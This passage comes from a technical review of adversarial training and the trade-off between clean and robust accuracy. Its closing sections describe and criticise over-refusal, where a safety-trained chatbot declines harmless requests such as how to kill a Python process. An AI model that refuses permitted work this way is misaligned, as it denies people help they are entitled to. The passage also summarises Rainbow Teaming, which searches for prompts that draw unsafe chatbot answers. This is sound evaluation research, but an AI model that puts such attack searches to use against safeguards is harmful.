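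On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Robust Alignment reached 83.7% clean accuracy and 47.9% under AutoAttack, 0.8 and 1.2 points higher than ordinary adversarial training. It beat its closest competitor, the earlier consistency method Cons-AT, by only 0.3 and 0.2 points, no more than the variation between runs. The most convincing result comes from adding Robust Alignment to the code of another method, ReBAT, which raised clean accuracy from 82.1% to 82.8% and robust accuracy from 50.7% to 51.7%. Because both versions share the same code, this is fairly good evidence of a small improvement.

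The wider comparisons are weaker evidence. Wang, Ye and colleagues report each method at only one balance between clean and robust accuracy, and rank the methods by the average of the two. On CIFAR-100, their method's average is 0.5 points higher than those of nine related methods, a smaller gain than TRADES got from a change of $\beta$. They compare with HAT only on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, HAT's published ResNet-18 result from 2022 is more than a point higher than theirs in both clean and robust accuracy.

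### Unbalanced classes

An attack limit can also vary by class. In many real datasets a few classes supply most of the images, and networks tend to favour those classes when unsure. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, published in May, attack rare classes more strongly during training, which pushes the boundary away from them. The limit for class $y$ is

$$\epsilon_y = (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon + \alpha\,\epsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\sqrt{\log K_{y'}}}$$

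Here $\epsilon$ is the usual limit, $P(y')$ is the share of class $y'$ in the data, and $K_y$ is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class $y$. The setting $\alpha$ controls how much the limits differ. Suppose 90% of the images show pandas and 10% show gibbons, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$. The limit is 7.2/255 for pandas and 15.2/255 for gibbons, and the average over the dataset is still 8/255. The limits start at zero and grow to these values during training, so that the attacked images do not change too abruptly while the network is still changing fast.

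Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested the new limits on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class has 50 times as many images as its smallest. Adding the limits to ordinary adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 58.3% to 61.6% and AutoAttack accuracy from 26.2% to 27.5%. The limits also improved AT-BSL, a stronger baseline that already corrects the loss for class sizes and uses more varied images, raising clean accuracy from 77.1% to 77.6% and robust accuracy from 34.6% to 37.5%.

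They also plotted whole trade-off curves, which few of the other papers do. As they lengthened the period over which the limits grew from nothing to 80% of training, the curve moved towards higher clean and robust accuracy. Lengthening it too far raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness, and the gains were smaller on ResNet-18 than on a wide network. This is good evidence that the method shifts the trade-off curve for unbalanced data. In a balanced dataset no class is rarer than another, so the class limits have no imbalance to correct and only the gradual start still applies.

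### Updating fewer weights

The sparse fine-tuning method of Wang, Ding and Wang, from October 2026, updates only those weights of a pretrained network that had the largest gradients in a short trial of adversarial training. It doesn't change the loss or the attack. The other weights stay fixed, which might be expected to preserve clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 results list clean accuracy first and AutoAttack accuracy second.

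| Network | All weights updated | Selected weights only | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.0 / 41.2 | 82.6 / 41.6 | 79.5 / 38.6 |
| ViT-S | 83.1 / 40.5 | 78.1 / 38.5 | 75.6 / 35.0 |
| Swin-B | 72.0 / 35.9 | 67.4 / 33.2 | 67.3 / 29.9 |

The method outperforms LoRA on all three networks, but on two of them it has lower clean and robust accuracy than full training. On the third, ViT-B, it gains 0.4 points of robust accuracy over full training and loses 2.5 points of clean accuracy, a worse trade-off than any step on the TRADES curve above. With the TRADES loss, updating only the selected weights gave 87.0% clean and 41.0% robust accuracy, compared with 86.2% and 41.4% for updating all of them, so it shifted the balance toward clean accuracy without improving both.

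Wang, Ding and Wang acknowledge that the trade-off remains. The method reduces peak memory on ViT-B from 6.6 GiB to 5.6 GiB, but it does not save time, because the training program still computes every gradient.

### Choosing the balance after training

All these methods fix the balance during training, so changing it requires retraining. *MixedNUTS* (2024) instead blends the outputs of two trained networks, one robust and one ordinary. This works if the robust network's confidence is high when it classifies an attacked image correctly and low when it misclassifies an ordinary one.

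For example, suppose the robust network's probabilities count for 60% of the blend and the ordinary network's for 40%.

| Image of a panda | Robust network, "panda" | Ordinary network, "panda" | Blend, "panda" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Attacked | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Attacked, robust network less sure | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

The blend is right in the first two cases, although each network is wrong in one of them. In the third, the blend is wrong because the ordinary network's confident mistake outweighs the robust network's answer. MixedNUTS reduces such failures by rescaling the robust network's raw scores with a nonlinear formula before blending, which widens the difference between its confident and unsure answers. A search over candidate values sets the formula's parameters and the mixing weight, and neither network needs further training.

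On CIFAR-10, the blend reaches 95.2% clean accuracy and 69.7% robust accuracy. Its main drawback is that every prediction requires both networks, which together have 499.5 million weights. Compared with the best network of Wang, Pang and colleagues, the blend's clean accuracy is 1.9 points higher and its robust accuracy 1.0 point lower, with nearly twice as many weights. An earlier blend, which used a third network to set the mixture, had 566.9 million weights and the same clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was 1.7 points lower.

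In 2024 that was a good trade-off for anyone who could run two networks. Huang and colleagues' best single network has since reached almost the same clean accuracy with 2.3 points higher robust accuracy, so developers no longer need a blend to get clean accuracy this high.

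## Controlling the mix of ordinary and targeted data

Developers can also protect clean accuracy by adjusting the mixing ratio, the proportion of ordinary to targeted data in a training round. The simplest way is to try several fixed values. *CCLab* (2026), a study of programs that regulate internet traffic, treats the ratio as a setting to tune this way. But the same change in the ratio can affect two models differently. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), researchers trained image classifiers on a random mixture of unaltered images and images attacked at several strengths. When they doubled the weight on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, clean accuracy rose by 0.7 points on a ResNet-18 and 0.4 points on a WideResNet-28-10. Robust accuracy at an attack strength of 8/255 rose by 1.4 points on the ResNet-18 but fell by 1.6 points on the WideResNet.

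A feedback rule uses clean performance after each round to choose the next round's data. Two 2026 papers take this approach, one for a physics surrogate and one for a language model. Both report large gains, but neither shows that feedback works better than a well-chosen fixed ratio.

### The adaptive ratio

Roy, Chakraborty and Alam published the simpler system in April 2026. Their surrogate of Burgers' equation takes the state of a one-dimensional flow at 64 points and predicts its state one unit of time later. An attack adds a smooth bump, about 20 points wide, anywhere in the starting flow. The bump can be up to 0.3 high, which is 30% to 60% of the flow's typical peak. Differential evolution is used to find bumps that cause large prediction errors, and a simulator supplies the true output for every altered flow.

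1. Simulate 50 ordinary starting flows and train the surrogate on them. Set α, the minimum share of ordinary samples in each new batch, to 0.4.
2. Attack the surrogate on validation inputs to find where it is weak.
3. Compare its clean error with the previous round's. If the error has grown by more than 10%, raise α by 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.7. If it has fallen by more than 10% and is below 5%, lower α by 0.05, down to a minimum of 0.3. Otherwise leave α alone.
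4. Simulate 20 new flows. At least a share α of them are ordinary, and the rest have bumps in the places where the surrogate is weak.
5. Add the new flows to the training set, retrain, and go back to step 2 until the set holds 600 flows.

With α at 0.4, a batch contains 8 ordinary and 12 targeted samples. If clean error rises from 2.0% to 2.3% after training on this batch, a 15% increase, α goes up to 0.5 and the next batch contains 10 of each. If clean error then drops to 1.9%, a 17% fall, α goes down to 0.45 and the following batch contains 9 ordinary and 11 targeted samples. Because α rises in larger steps than it falls, the rule favours clean accuracy.

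### Results on Burgers' equation

Roy, Chakraborty and Alam compared five strategies, each with 600 training simulations. They measured robust error against a new simulation of the altered flow, so a correct response to the bump does not count as an error.

| Training data | Denoising layer | Clean error | Robust error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flows only | No | 3.27% | 12.15% | 15.42% |
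| 40% ordinary, 60% with random bumps | No | 3.97% | 4.53% | 8.49% |
| Ordinary flows only | Yes | 2.59% | 2.64% | 5.22% |
| Adaptive | No | 1.69% | 1.74% | 3.42% |
| Adaptive | Yes | 1.21% | 0.83% | 2.04% |

The adaptive data cut clean error by about half and robust error by 86% compared with ordinary data alone. Adding the denoising layer lowered both errors further.

The denoising layer compresses the 64 input values into 32 numbers, expands them to 64 again and blends the result with the original input in a proportion that the network learns. The layer may simply make the surrogate better at its task, since it also lowered clean error when the training data contained no bumps. Roy, Chakraborty and Alam argue that the compression filters out the attack, but this explanation does not fit the experiment well. The right answer is the solution for the altered flow, so removing the bump would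 make the prediction wrong. Removing it would also be difficult, because ordinary flows here are sums of four long waves, and a bump this wide consists almost entirely of equally long waves and a constant shift.

### What the adaptive ratio contributed

Roy, Chakraborty and Alam say that the adaptive ratio prevents the loss of clean accuracy. They did not run the same procedure with α fixed, so their results cannot show how much the adjustments helped. If α had stayed at 0.4 throughout, about 45% of the final training set would have been ordinary data, and clean error might have been just as low.

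A larger share of ordinary data cannot by itself explain why clean error fell to 1.69%, so something else in the adaptive procedure must have helped. The rule can only replace targeted samples with ordinary ones, and the surrogate trained on ordinary samples alone had a clean error of 3.27%.

Better placement of the bumps is one possible explanation for the drop in robust error from 4.53% to 1.74% and in clean error from 3.97% to 1.69%, but it would be a surprising one. Attacks differ only in the bump's position and height. The strategy with random bumps used 360 of them, more than five for each of the 64 positions, so it should already have covered most of the possible attacks.

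The other possible explanation for the gain is longer training. The non-adaptive surrogates were trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. The adaptive ones were trained for 200 epochs at the start and another 100 after each of about 28 batches, about 3,000 in total. Many of those passes were over small training sets, so the number of samples processed is a fairer measure. A non-adaptive surrogate processed about 120,000 samples and an adaptive one about 960,000, eight times as many. This calculation assumes that each update continues from the previous weights, as the description suggests. Training the non-adaptive surrogates for equally long would show how much of the gain comes from the data.

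The adaptive strategies also used more simulations than the comparison suggests. The limit of 600 covers only the training set, but the algorithm measures robust error in every round, and each attacked input needs its own simulation. The rule for α never uses these measurements.

The robust errors may be too low. The best surrogate has a robust error of 0.83%, which is less than its clean error of 1.21%. A search for the largest error on the same inputs could not produce this, because a bump of zero height is allowed and would give the clean error. Either the two figures come from different inputs or the search maximized something else, perhaps the change in the surrogate's own output, which Roy and colleagues used as the score for the heat exchanger.

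Roy, Chakraborty and Alam call the results preliminary. They trained each surrogate once, on one equation, and used the same kind of attack to find failures and to test the result. The experiment is reasonable evidence that simulated labels let a surrogate improve on both clean and altered inputs at the same time, but very weak evidence for the feedback rule.

### Weaknesses in the rule

The rule compares clean error only with the previous round's, so it can miss a slow rise. Five successive rises of 9% compound to 54%, but none passes the 10% threshold. The table compares this rule with an invented alternative that has a fixed clean-error target of 2.0%. The alternative raises α by 0.1 for every 10% by which clean error exceeds the target, up to the same maximum of 0.7.

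| Round | Clean error | α, compared with the last round | α, compared with a fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2.18% | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 2.38% | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 2.59% | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 2.82% | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 3.08% | 0.40 | 0.70 |

In *Ctrl-A*, Christensen, Bench and colleagues (2026) use a fixed target to control a different kind of training data, images distorted by operations such as rotation and colour changes. After each phase of training, they divide the average loss on the distorted training images by the loss on held-out images. They weaken the distortions if this ratio is above the target and strengthen them if it is below. The corrections accumulate, so even a small gap has a growing effect while it lasts.

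Someone has to choose a fixed target, and may set it too low. If a clean error of 2.0% were unattainable, α would stay at its maximum and the surrogate would get little targeted data. Comparing clean error with its best value so far would avoid this. With a 10% threshold, that rule would respond to the second rise in the table.

Random variation between rounds can also cause the original rule to raise α when clean error has not worsened overall. For example, if clean error alternates between 2.0% and 2.3%, α climbs from 0.4 to 0.7 in nine rounds because each rise in error adds 0.1 to α and each fall subtracts only 0.05.

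The growing training set causes the opposite mistake. More data should lower clean error by itself. If targeted data slows this improvement without reversing it, clean error still falls, and the rule may add more targeted data. The rule can detect a rise in clean error, but it can't detect when a different mixture would have made the error lower.

Even a correct change to α takes a long time to have much effect, because α applies only to the newest batch. Once the training set holds 400 samples, raising α from 0.4 to 0.5 changes two of the next 20, less than half a percent of the total. For a faster effect, a developer could apply α to the whole training set by drawing older targeted samples less often.

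### Choosing which failures to use

In *Learning What to Fail On* (August 2026), Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues use feedback to decide which failures to train on. Their system works on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. They aim to improve RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights already trained on SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs written by people.

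1. Take a premise and a desired label. Find six similar labelled pairs, two for each label, and show them to a larger language model, Llama 4 Scout, which writes a new hypothesis.
2. Discard the pair if RoBERTa gives the desired label, so that only failures remain.
3. Ask three other language models to label the pair. Keep it only if all three give the desired label.
4. Sort the remaining failures into clusters of similar pairs. One cluster might contain errors about negation and another errors about numbers.
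5. Choose some of the clusters and draw a fixed number of pairs from them.
6. Mix these pairs with original training data, retrain RoBERTa and measure the result. Use the measurement to improve the next choice of clusters.

For example, Llama received a premise about children smiling and waving at a camera and the label "contradiction", and wrote that the children are asleep. If RoBERTa predicts "neutral", the pair goes to the judges. They remove label errors, which are concentrated among the pairs that RoBERTa gets wrong.

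A contextual bandit makes the choice in step 5. This learning method takes a description of each option, picks some of them and receives a reward only for those it picked. The description of a cluster includes its size, RoBERTa's average loss and uncertainty on it, how much it differs from earlier choices, and the past reward from similar clusters. A small network turns this description into a probability of choosing the cluster. The chosen clusters then share the budget in proportion to their size. For example, with a budget of 400 pairs, two chosen clusters of 600 and 200 pairs supply 300 and 100.

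After retraining, the reward is

$$G = \Delta_{\text{rob}} - \beta_f\,\Delta_{\text{forget}} - \beta_c\,\Delta_{\text{cost}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{rob}}$ is the gain in accuracy on a validation set of hard examples. $\Delta_{\text{forget}}$ is the loss of accuracy on a validation set of ordinary examples, or zero if there is no loss. $\Delta_{\text{cost}}$ is the share of the data budget used. The weights $\beta_f$ and $\beta_c$ set how much forgetting and data use count.

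Suppose $\beta_f$ is 2, $\beta_c$ is 0.005, and a round uses its whole budget, raising accuracy on hard examples by 2 points and lowering accuracy on ordinary examples by half a point. The reward is 0.02 − 0.01 − 0.005, or 0.005. If accuracy on ordinary examples had fallen by 1.5 points instead, the reward would be −0.015. The training procedure compares each reward with a running average and makes similar choices more likely in later rounds if the reward is above the average, or less likely if it is below.

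The cost term probably has little effect. The chosen clusters share the whole budget no matter how few there are, so the cost is about 1 in every round unless the clusters hold too few pairs to fill the budget. The feedback also doesn't change the mixing ratio, which Kazoom and colleagues fix in advance. The forgetting penalty can therefore steer training away from harmful kinds of failure, but it cannot reduce the share of failures in the mixture.

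### Results by mixing ratio

Kazoom and colleagues tested five mixing ratios on three test sets. SNLI represents ordinary data, MultiNLI covers many more kinds of writing, and ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to fool language models. The middle columns give accuracy by ratio of original to targeted pairs, and the last column gives accuracy at 4:1 without judges.

| Test set | Before | 0:1 | 1:1 | 2:1 | 3:1 | 4:1 | 4:1, no judges |
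|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 88.5% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 92.3% | 92.4% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| ANLI | 75.0% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% | 80.9% | 81.0% | 78.9% |
| MultiNLI | 54.7% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 70.6% | 69.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% |

The direction of these ratios is uncertain because the paper contradicts itself. Its formula defines the last setting as the whole original training set plus four times as many targeted pairs, but the judges approved only about 6,600 pairs from one retrieval method and 6,000 from the other. The table uses the reverse reading, which needs far fewer targeted pairs and puts the settings in a sensible order, from no original data to mostly original data.

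On this reading, more original data helps, but a 2:1 ratio already gives most of the benefit on SNLI and ANLI. Going from 2:1 to 4:1 adds only 0.3 points on each, so a rule that adjusted the ratio during training would add little there.

The table shows no forgetting. Training on targeted pairs alone raised RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI, its original task, by 2 points. A forgetting penalty may still be useful for other models, but there was no loss to prevent in this experiment. SNLI accuracy may have risen partly because RoBERTa had not finished learning the task. Kazoom and colleagues do not report a control run with the same amount of further training on SNLI alone.

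The judges add 0.9 points on SNLI and 2.0 points on each of the other sets. Most of the improvement occurs without them, including 15 of the 17 points on MultiNLI. In a separate test on SNLI with one retrieval method, accuracy was 91.0% with one judge, 91.5% with two and 92.1% with three. In the main results, the same method reached 91.6% with no judges. If these figures are comparable, filtering helped only when all three judges had to agree. With three much smaller judges, accuracy was 91.0%.

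Two of the three main judges have 27 billion and 32 billion weights, more than 200 times as many as RoBERTa, and Llama is also far larger. Some of the improvement may come from RoBERTa learning what these models know about language, whether or not the examples target its failures. The best check is a run without the failure filter in step 2, which reached only 89.2% on SNLI. This suggests that targeting helps, but the figure comes from a set of comparisons that conflicts with the team's earlier results.

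### Problems with the starting scores

The 75% starting accuracy that Kazoom and colleagues report for RoBERTa on ANLI is hard to reconcile with other work. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the test set, found that a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 31.1%, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing. Training that included ANLI's own examples raised the score only to 53.7%. Kazoom and colleagues' starting model was trained on SNLI alone. Their results table also lists 57.9% for T5-XXL, a much larger model trained on synthetic data. They may have tested on a different selection of ANLI examples, so the 6-point gain is weak evidence of how their method would perform on the standard test.

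RoBERTa-base's starting score on MultiNLI, 54.7%, looks too low. The four other models to which Kazoom and colleagues applied their method started between 61.9% and 68.1%, yet RoBERTa-base had the second-highest starting scores of the five on SNLI and ANLI. It gained 17.3 points on MultiNLI, while the others gained 4.7 or 4.8 each. Most of RoBERTa-base's gain probably comes from a problem with the starting model or its test.

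The paper also reports two sets of results for paraphrasing, a simpler way to enlarge the training set. In the main results table, RoBERTa-base trained on paraphrases scores 84.7% on SNLI and 50.0% on MultiNLI. In a later table, it scores 90.7% and 68.4%. Compared with the later figures, the new method's advantage is 1.9 points on SNLI and 3.6 on MultiNLI, which is still useful but much less striking.

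### Whether the bandit helped

Kazoom and colleagues report several tests in which they replaced the bandit with simpler rules and kept everything else the same.

| How the failures are chosen | SNLI | ANLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 92.6% | 81.0% | 72.0% |
| Clusters with the highest loss | 91.0% | 78.5% | 69.7% |
| Clusters with the lowest confidence | 90.8% | 78.1% | 69.2% |
| Single failures, without clusters | 90.9% | 78.2% | 69.1% |
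| Random clusters | 89.7% | 76.5% | 66.2% |

Taken alone, these results would be good evidence for learning which failures to use. On SNLI, a bandit that stopped learning after the first round reached 91.2%. An impractical version that retrained RoBERTa separately on each cluster to find the most useful clusters reached 93.4%, so the bandit seemed close to the best possible choice.

But the same team had already published the same scores for a system without clusters or a bandit. *VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) used the same generator, judges and target model. Its main table contains 90 accuracy figures for different test sets, retrieval methods and mixing ratios, and all 90 appear in the 2026 paper, identical to the hundredth of a point. The 2025 table has a column for whether the judges filtered the data, and the same column is labelled "Reward-Guided" in the 2026 table.

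Retraining with a new selection method would almost certainly change some of these numbers, so the main results in the 2026 paper most likely come from the earlier system. If so, they measure the effect of targeted data and judges, but not of the bandit. They also cast doubt on the comparison with simpler rules. In that comparison, removing the clusters lowers SNLI accuracy to 90.9%, yet *VAULT* had no clusters and reached 92.6%. The 2026 paper also reports 92.6% for a version that keeps only examples above a fixed reward threshold, although its method section says that the bandit has replaced such thresholds.

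The paper's theoretical limit on how far the training mixture can move in one round is correct but weak. If chosen failures replace a share η of the mixture, it moves by at most 2η, on a scale where 2 is the greatest possible distance between two distributions. These shifts can add up over several rounds, and replacing 20% of the mixture in each of five rounds would leave only 33% of the original. The paper's procedure avoids this by returning to the original data in every round, which protects ordinary performance more directly than the bound does.

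### The two systems as controllers

| | Adaptive ratio | Failure-mode bandit |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Clean error | Accuracy on ordinary and hard examples, and data used |
| What it compares with | The previous round | The previous round |
| What it changes | The share of ordinary samples in the next batch | Which kinds of failure enter the next round |
| Smallest loss it responds to | More than 10% of the current error | Any measured loss |
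| What it needs held out | Ordinary examples, and inputs to attack | Ordinary examples and hard examples |

The bandit handles a slow decline in clean accuracy better because its forgetting penalty has no threshold, so five small losses lower the reward five times. But a large enough gain on hard examples can outweigh any amount of forgetting. The adaptive ratio doesn't use performance on altered inputs to set α, so robust gains can't offset a rise in clean error. It can still fail to prevent that rise, because α has a maximum of 0.7, which leaves space for targeted samples in every batch.

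The adaptive ratio responds sooner than the bandit because one bad round is enough to change the next batch, although the effect on the whole training set is small. The bandit learns more slowly because each retraining gives it a single reward for all the clusters it chose. If it picks the negation and number clusters and accuracy rises, both get credit, even if only one helped. It needs many rounds with different combinations to determine which one did. When it does change its choice, however, the new failures replace the old ones at once, because each round's mixture contains only original data and the latest selection.

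Both systems need enough held-out data to detect a small loss in accuracy. With 1,200 examples, the number that Kazoom and colleagues used to choose their training settings, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Testing the old and new models on the same examples removes some of this noise, but a half-point loss could still easily be due to chance. A bandit that responds to every measured loss will learn partly from noise, while a rule with a threshold will miss some real losses.

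The held-out examples also have to be separate from the final test set, because the feedback adapts the training data to them. Roy, Chakraborty and Alam define clean error on test data and do not mention a separate set for adjusting α. If they used the same examples for both, the final clean error may be slightly too low, though a rule that changes only one or two samples per batch is unlikely to overfit them much. The risk is greater for the bandit, because its choices determine all the targeted data in a round.

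## Language models trained on their own failures

Text can't be altered by small changes to pixel values, as images can, so failure points for language models usually come from people or from other language models. The labels on these examples are judgements, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and most studies pay extra people to check them. The loss of accuracy also takes different forms than in image models. A language model may lose some of a skill it had, such as arithmetic, or start refusing harmless requests after safety training.

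### People as the search method

Adversarial NLI, the hard test set in the bandit experiment, began as an attempt to run the whole loop with people searching for the model's failures. Nie and colleagues ran three rounds.

1. Show a writer a short passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and ask for a hypothesis that fits the label but fools the model.
2. Show the writer the model's prediction. If it is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
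3. Ask two other people to label each hypothesis that fooled the model, and a third if they disagree.
4. Train a stronger model on the data so far, including hypotheses that did not fool the old one, and start the next round.

On Wikipedia passages, confirmed failures fell from 18.3% of hypotheses in the first round to 6.9% in the third, and the average time to find one rose from 199 to 337 seconds. Some of this change came from switching to a better architecture, RoBERTa, after the first round.

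The new data barely changed RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary pairs, which went from 92.7% to 92.6% on SNLI and from 90.6% to 91.0% on MultiNLI. BERT, an older model, lost 0.4 points on SNLI and 1.1 on MultiNLI. Nie and colleagues also replaced part of the ordinary training data with adversarial pairs, keeping the total size fixed. RoBERTa's accuracy on the first round's development examples rose from 48.0% to 73.3%, while its accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI changed by at most 0.1 points. Training only on adversarial pairs gave 83.5% accuracy on SNLI, but that training set was also much smaller.

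### Questions chosen because they fooled a model

SNLI and MultiNLI were both in RoBERTa's training data, so these results are weak evidence about other kinds of text. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested other kinds of text with a randomised experiment. They asked 741 people to write five questions about each passage and mark the answers in the text. They randomly assigned each writer either to work without a model or to earn a bonus for every question that fooled one, which was either BERT or ELECTRA. All groups used the same passages.

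The researchers then built training sets of equal size. For example, if two of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT, one set got those two, another got two drawn at random from all the questions the BERT group wrote about the passage, and a third got two standard questions written by people who weren't trying to fool a model.

BERT trained on the standard questions did significantly better than BERT trained on the adversarial ones on 9 of 12 outside datasets. The next table shows the effect of adding about 11,300 new questions to RoBERTa's original 23,100. Scores are the percentage of answers that match exactly, averaged over the datasets in each column.

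| Training data | Original task | 12 outside datasets | 3 adversarial test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions only | 73.5 | 46.6 | 26.7 |
| Plus standard questions | 73.0 | 47.7 | 28.7 |
| Plus a random draw from the BERT group | 72.8 | 47.0 | 37.0 |
| Plus only questions that fooled BERT | 72.6 | 42.2 | 36.9 |

Training only on the questions that fooled BERT lowered the average score on outside datasets by 4.4 points. A random sample of the same writers' questions gave the same 10-point gain on adversarial tests without lowering that average. Most of the drop therefore came from discarding the questions that BERT answered correctly. A developer who checked only the original task would have missed the drop, because the score on that task hardly changed.

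Discarding the questions that BERT answered correctly changed the mix of question types. In the development data, 148 of 1,130 standard questions started with "when", compared with 103 in the random draw and only 50 among those that fooled BERT, which was probably good at dates. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT therefore gets few of the plain factual questions that fill most other datasets. Unlike the other outside datasets, DROP usually benefited from training on adversarial questions, but its creators had also collected it adversarially.

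### Twenty rounds instead of one

Kaushik and colleagues collected a single round of data against fixed models. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when collection and retraining continue for many rounds, using only ten passages to make this feasible. In each of 20 rounds, people wrote 550 hypotheses under each of three conditions: with no model, with a model that never changed, and with a model retrained after every round. Other people checked the labels.

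Researchers wrote the almost 1,000 test hypotheses about the same ten passages without interacting with a model. After four rounds, standard data still gave the highest accuracy. Accuracy then levelled off with standard data but kept rising with adversarial data. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the updated loop made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on standard data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people.

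The standard data may have stopped helping because models could learn shortcuts from it. A classifier that saw the hypothesis without the passage correctly guessed the label for 75.4% of the standard examples, but only 69.7% of those from the updated loop. The adversarial hypotheses were also longer and more varied. Each cost about twice as much, but Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value over many rounds.

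The two studies tested different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict what Kaushik and colleagues found. Wallace and colleagues had around 700 training examples for every passage and tested on those passages, while Kaushik and colleagues had about three questions per passage and tested on other datasets. When Wallace and colleagues used two outside test sets, the models from all three conditions scored about the same after twenty rounds as the model they had started with.

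The way examples were selected may also partly explain the absence of harm. Wallace and colleagues trained on every hypothesis that passed the label check, whether or not it had fooled the model. Their training set was therefore closer to the random draw in the question-answering study, which did little damage, than to the set of successes, which did a lot. Nobody has varied the number of rounds and the selection rule in the same experiment, so it is hard to say how much each matters.

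### A filter for injuries in stories

Safety researchers care more about rare failures than about average accuracy. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model adds one sentence to a three-sentence story, and a classifier must block any continuation in which a character gets hurt.

"Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" describes a classifier first trained on 166,210 labelled story excerpts. Three sets of examples targeting its failures were then added in turn: 1,492 that contractors wrote by hand, 12,514 paraphrases of such examples by GPT-3, and 4,904 that contractors wrote with a tool that suggested edits. Each set replaced an equal number of ordinary excerpts, so the training set stayed the same size. After the third addition, about 11% of the training set was targeted examples.

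With the tool, contractors took 13 minutes on average to find a new failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 to 44 minutes. New failures also tended to be milder, with an injury implied rather than described, though this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that they exposed old weaknesses rather than ones the training had created.

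For ordinary inputs, the researchers labelled 100,033 fresh excerpts, of which 2,447 contained an injury.

| Training data | Injuries missed | Harmless excerpts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 2 | 25.5% |
| Plus hand-written failures | 3 | 27.0% |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% |
| Plus tool-assisted failures | 2 | 24.5% |

Ziegler and colleagues conclude that adversarial training did not hurt ordinary performance, but the result is a little weaker than it looks. They set each classifier's threshold as strictly as they could without making the filtered stories noticeably worse, so story quality had to stay about level and a loss in performance would have shown up mainly as more missed injuries. With only two or three misses, even a doubling of the true rate could go unnoticed.

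All four classifiers reject about a quarter of harmless text. This matters little in a story generator, which can write another sentence. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be much less useful.

### Fine-tuning a chatbot on unsafe prompts

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applies the loop to a chatbot, Llama 2-chat 7B. Its search uses language models to produce varied prompts that draw unsafe answers. The researchers collected 1,500 of these prompts and kept 300 for testing. They had a larger model write safe refusals to the other 1,200, then fine-tuned the chatbot on those prompts and refusals.

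| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to the 300 test prompts | 92% | 0.3% |
| Unsafe answers when the search runs again | 92% | 39% |
| Safety score | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.518 | 0.513 |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic problems | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 41.2% | 40.5% |

GPT-4 judged whether answers were unsafe, and a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, scored them for safety and helpfulness. The 39% rate is the fairer measure of robustness because the new search targets the retrained model, and it is still less than half the original rate.

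All three measures of general ability fell slightly. The drop on GSM8K is about seven questions out of some 1,300, and the researchers give no error bars for these scores, so any one of the drops could be due to chance. They describe the general capabilities as undiminished, and attribute the lower helpfulness score to fine-tuning only on adversarial prompts. They suggest that mixing in ordinary helpful conversations would probably fix it, but they left that for later work. Samvelyan (2024) reports in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that the method helped Meta evaluate and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models.

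### Refusal of harmless requests

Every answer in that fine-tuning set was a refusal. A model can fit such data by learning which requests are dangerous, or by learning to refuse anything that sounds like them. In the second case, the model also declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal. For example, a model that associates the word "kill" with refusal may decline to answer the software question "How do I kill a Python process?"

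To measure over-refusal, a tester writes harmless requests that look harmful, gives them to the model, and has a person or a judge model decide whether each reply answers, partly answers or refuses. The over-refusal rate is the share of these requests that the model refuses. Reports should give it alongside the share of harmful requests that the model answers, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on that measure but have an over-refusal rate of 100%. The over-refusal rate plays the role that clean accuracy plays for an image classifier, and the share of harmful requests answered plays the role of robust accuracy.

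General benchmarks are a poor substitute for testing over-refusal directly. If 1% of ordinary requests are harmless but resemble harmful ones, and safety training raises the model's refusal rate on them from 10% to 50%, the refusal rate over all ordinary requests rises by only 0.4 percentage points. An average helpfulness score would barely change, and an arithmetic score would not change at all, but a nurse asking about dangerous doses would notice. The scores in *Rainbow Teaming* are therefore compatible with either no over-refusal or quite a lot of it.

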